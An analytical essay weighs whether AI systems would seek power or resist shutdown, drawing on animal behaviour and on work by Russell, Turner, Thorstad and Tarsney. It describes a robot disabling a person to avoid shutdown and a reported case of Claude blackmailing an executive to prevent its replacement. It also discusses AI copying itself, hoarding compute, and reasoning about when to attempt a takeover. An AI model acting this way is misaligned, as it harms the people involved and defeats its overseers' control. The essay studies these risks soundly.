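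Defenders of instrumental convergence argue that a system can have reason to protect itself without having evolved a survival instinct. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a September 2019 online exchange about Zador and LeCun's article. In it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables that person. However small the chance of an interruption, the robot's best plan includes pressing the button, because it cannot get its reward once it is off.

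If the chance of an interruption is 1 per cent, the robot delivers the coffee 99 per cent of the time when it leaves the button alone and every time when it presses the button. Zador objected that people would retaliate. If pressing the button creates a 2 per cent chance that someone else stops the robot, the robot does better to leave it alone. Russell replied that his claim was only about the problem as he had defined it. His example shows that a reason to avoid shutdown can arise without evolution, but the strength of that reason depends on what the robot would lose by resisting.

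LeCun answered that designers could add safeguards to the robot's objective, and that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He also claimed that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hardwired drives, since otherwise non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate. Orangutans are a poor test because an animal that lives mostly alone would gain little from high rank, so someone who accepts instrumental convergence would not expect it to seek rank. A better test would need an animal that could benefit from rank, could understand this, and had inherited no drive for it. Such animals are hard to find because selection tends to produce the drive where rank is beneficial.

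In a later essay for Human Progress, Boudry does address instrumental convergence. He argues that evolved animals have goals that persist from one situation to the next, whereas designers can make a machine's goals conditional, so that it pursues them only while it is running and subject to further instructions. A chess program does not resist being switched off, even when it is about to win. Boudry claims that today's language models, which produce text by continuing what they are given, are just as indifferent to shutdown. This claim is disputed. In a simulated company that Boudry himself describes, Anthropic's model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless the executive cancelled its replacement.

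Boudry attributes the model's blackmail threat to role-play. Every detail of the scenario pointed towards blackmail, he writes, and the model continued the story the way human writing suggests it would go. If he is right, evolved drives could also influence language models through their training text, which is full of people who fear death and scheme for advantage. A model could then act like an evolved creature in some situations even though natural selection never shaped it. Boudry accepts that this is a real concern, whether or not the model has any lasting wish to survive.

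### Selection rewards holding resources directly

The main weakness of the animal evidence is that it may not show convergence. Boudry and Friederich note that an instinct for getting resources helps an animal pass on its genes in almost all circumstances. Selection can therefore add a drive for land to an animal that already has hunger and fear. Such an animal would seek land even if its hunger and fear gave it no reason to. Wanting land would then be a separate drive rather than a result of its other drives converging on land.

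Counting more species does not solve the problem. Suppose we would expect 80 per cent of species with defendable land to hold territories, whether their other drives led them to it or selection had given them a separate drive for it. Finding that 80 per cent do so would not help us decide which explanation is right, whether we looked at ten species or a thousand.

Resources too new for animals to have evolved a drive for them provide better evidence. The chimpanzees that saved tokens could not have inherited a liking for them, so their behavior supports the idea that existing drives can lead an animal to seek a new resource. But the tokens got them only food, so this was not a case of several drives converging on one resource.

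Money serves many drives and is recent in evolutionary terms, but it may still appeal to older drives, such as a drive to gain rank or to keep stores full. A man who hoards money could be responding to it much as a woodpecker responds to an empty storage hole, in which case selection would also partly explain his hoarding.

If most animals seek resources because their hunger, fear and other drives lead them to, we have more reason to expect the same of a machine trained on something else than if selection rewarded animals for holding those resources.

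### How many independent cases there are

Honeybees, acorn woodpeckers and red squirrels all store food. The last common ancestor of insects, birds and mammals lived more than 500 million years ago and is unlikely to have stored anything, so the habit probably evolved separately in each group, and perhaps several times within some of them.

The number of species that store food is a poor guide to the number of origins. Two crows that inherited caching from the same ancestor are closer to one case than to two. If *n* species resemble one another with an average correlation of *ρ*, they tell us about as much about an average as

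*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent species would. Twenty species with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two. The difference can matter in practice, as it did for the apparent link between rank and fertility in female primates.

Food storing evolved separately in insects, birds and mammals, which is independent evidence that it helps animals reproduce when food is seasonal and keeps well. But selection favoured reproduction in all three groups, so these cases are not independent tests of whether agents with different goals would converge on storing resources.

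We also have to count the lineages in which the behaviour did not evolve. Most animals don't defend a territory. If ten lineages began storing food and ninety others with the same opportunity did not, a list of only the ten would make storing look inevitable.

Domestic animals are a useful comparison because breeders selected them by different standards, but they are an imperfect test because they began with the drives of their wild ancestors. An AI system trained from scratch inherits no drives, apart from what it learns from human text.

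### Reinforced power-seeking

In 2024 Turner proposed a way that training could produce a desire for power, much as selection might produce a desire for land. He assumes that people will set up AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably, which is hardly in doubt, since such systems are useful and companies can sell them. He adds that this process will reinforce behaviour that completes tasks, and that the behaviour will carry over to new tasks. Developers train systems with this aim, although it is hard to predict what will carry over.

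Turner then assumes that many tasks involve seeking power, which is plausible if power includes money, computing time and access to accounts. Far fewer tasks require a system to take control from people, so the assumption gives more reason to expect a drive for modest resources than a drive to dominate.

Next, he expects the system to complete these tasks by seeking power, and he expects training to reinforce this behavior repeatedly. Both expectations are reasonable for a system that has to find its own resources. A system that always receives what it needs from the user would have less opportunity to learn to seek power.

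His last premise is that the reinforced parts of the system will come to favour gaining power for the system's own sake as well as for the user's benefit. He calls this likely in one version of the argument and gives it only a decent chance in another. He concludes that the system may well seek power for itself when it can. In a mild case, it might reserve slightly more computing time than it needs, and in a severe one, it might copy itself to another computer in case something happened to the original.

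The last premise is the weakest, because the same rewards would also strengthen a habit of gathering resources for a task and giving them up afterwards. To see which habit training favours, suppose a completed task is worth 1 and a fraction *q* of tasks need extra computing time. One system always reserves it, wasting *c* whenever the task does not need it. A second system first judges whether the task needs it. In a fraction *e* of the tasks that do, it wrongly decides that they don't, and fails. Always reserving earns more if

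*e* > (1 − *q*)*c*/*q*

The table shows how often the second system must make this mistake before the first does better.

| Tasks that need extra time | Waste of 0.1 | Waste of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 1.1 per cent | 5.6 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 10 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 90 per cent | Never |

When most tasks need the resource and waste does little harm, a system that checks fairly carefully whether it needs the resource still does worse than one that acquires it without checking. Tinbergen suggested something similar about foxes, which might lose prey if they stopped to consider whether they were hungry. Training can therefore favour acquiring more than a task needs, and developers can discourage this by penalising waste or including more tasks that need nothing extra.

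This still falls short of Turner's conclusion. The fact that a system always reserves one block of computing time does not show that it would take a second or refuse to give back the first. If it never had the chance to do either in training, reinforcement could not have favoured either behaviour. The same applies to the imaginary birds that had time to make only one store.

Selection also rewards keeping a resource more directly than most training does. A red squirrel's midden can feed it for years and then pass to a daughter. In much training, the system loses whatever it holds when the task ends, so it gains from using resources but not from keeping them. Turner's last premise would be more plausible for a system trained on long projects in which money or access carried over from one task to the next.

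The two motives lead to different behaviour once the resource can no longer help. An agent that saves for the user's sake should hand back what is left when the user's project is over. Before then, the distinction may make little difference, because every agent has to stop deliberating at some point and act, and saving a little in case of trouble is sensible.

That suggests a test of the weak premise. Researchers could let a system finish its task, leave extra computing time available, and make clear that no later task will need it. A system that still took the extra computing time, or tried to keep what it already had, would fit Turner's account. Researchers could then retrain it with penalties for waste and see whether the behaviour disappeared everywhere or only in situations like those in training.

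### Keys and chests

An early experiment shows how a program can overvalue something that was useful in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to move through mazes containing keys and chests (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The program got a reward for every chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it could use every key. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. The program routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

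Collecting more keys than it needed delayed the program's rewards. In a maze with ten keys and three chests, seven keys are useless. If each key takes ten steps to collect and rewards lose 1 per cent of their value with every step, collecting all seven before opening any chest roughly halves the chests' value.

Thorstad writes that the program collected keys and ignored chests, but it did eventually open chests. Langosco and colleagues say that a goal of gathering keys plausibly explains its behaviour, but they acknowledge that other goals might too. They compare goals that substitute for the real objective with human desires for food and love, which evolution produced although it favoured reproduction. A substitute may be easier to learn than the real objective because it is simpler or offers more frequent rewards.

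The program illustrates how a means can become something like an end, which Turner's last premise requires. But it is a poor example of seeking a general-purpose resource, because keys only open chests. That makes them more like the seeds a nutcracker stores than like money.

Later work has focused on preventing such errors. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the task in which some mazes have three keys and ten chests and others have ten keys and three chests. Only the second kind clearly separates a program that seeks keys only to open chests from one that also seeks them for their own sake. A program trained only on the first kind has little opportunity to learn the difference.

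Results from a similar game suggest that a few informative examples can help a lot. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program usually ran past it to the end. It did much better if 2 per cent of its training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and also found that a program trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere.

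Thorstad doubts that systems trained on a vast range of human text would make the mistake with the keys. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model from OpenAI, and it explained that hoarding keys would be counterproductive. Its answer shows that it understood the game, but doesn't show how it would behave after being rewarded thousands of times for picking up keys. Similarly, people who only heard about the chocolate task could name a sensible number of chocolates, but people who did the task earned far more than they ate. Broad training probably makes crude errors less common, as Thorstad argues, but an agent's account of when to stop is weak evidence that it will stop then.

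### Whether animals pursue power, and how far

Tarsney treats one position as more powerful than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of results. In the simplest case, the more powerful position offers everything the other does and more. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose it, but isn't certain to, because the agent may have no use for the extra options. If the more powerful position improves on the other in every direction, as more money might, any agent that cares at all about what happens will choose it.

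Real choices are seldom so simple. Tarsney uses an example with five possible outcomes to prove that power cannot always rank the options of an agent with unknown goals. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome it chooses, leaving the other four equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to three in seven, with each of the rest at one in seven. The table shows the chance of success for two kinds of agent.

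| What the agent wants | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one particular outcome | 100 per cent | 86 per cent |
| To get one particular outcome | 25 per cent | 43 per cent |

The position that serves an animal with many drives best can change within a day. While it fears a hawk, it is better off in a position that rules out an attack. When it is looking for a rare mate, it is better off where it is more likely to find one, even if an attack remains possible there. We therefore should not expect many drives together to produce a steady preference for whatever an observer counts as more power.

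Thorstad gives another reason to doubt predictions based on counting options. He imagines offering an agent entry to "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent could never leave. If agents generally preferred more options, most would enter. But if a sophisticated agent would recognise that these states are all much alike, we can predict little about its choice from the number of options. Pigeons slightly preferred three keys to one when all three gave the same food, but that is very different from giving up everything else for extra keys.

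An animal with many drives can seek something widely useful. Great tits took more land when their neighbours disappeared, and male baboons compete for a rank that brings them mates. These examples are relevant to whether agents pursue power, but they do not show that the animals' other drives led them to seek land or rank, because natural selection could have favoured those behaviours directly.

Evidence from animals is much weaker on how far an agent would go. Many animals stopped because they were unable to go further. Tarsney's results are most predictive when an agent has a realistic chance of near-absolute power, and no animal had one. He also leaves open how much more likely most agents are to choose power, and whether gaining it requires taking it from others. In his example, friends ordering pizza are each so willing to defer that any one of them could decide the toppings. Animals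 cannot share high rank in this way, so evidence from rank may make power-seeking look more harmful to others than it has to be.

To disempower humanity, a system would also have to accept the harm to people. Thorstad suggests it might do so because it gave that harm too little weight or valued something else enough to outweigh it. A chimpanzee that kills a neighbour may have no drive to keep the neighbour alive, so we cannot infer from its behaviour how much weight a system trained on human writing and human feedback would give to human lives.

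Even an agent that gave them no weight might not risk trying to take complete power. Suppose complete power is worth 1 to it, a failed attempt is worth 0, and its present position is worth *w*. It should try only if its chance of success is greater than *w*. An agent that already gets 90 per cent of what it wants needs a chance above 90 per cent, while one that gets 5 per cent needs a chance above only 5 per cent. We can't estimate *w* for a machine from studies of nutcrackers or baboons, because it depends on what the machine wants and how much of that people already let it have.
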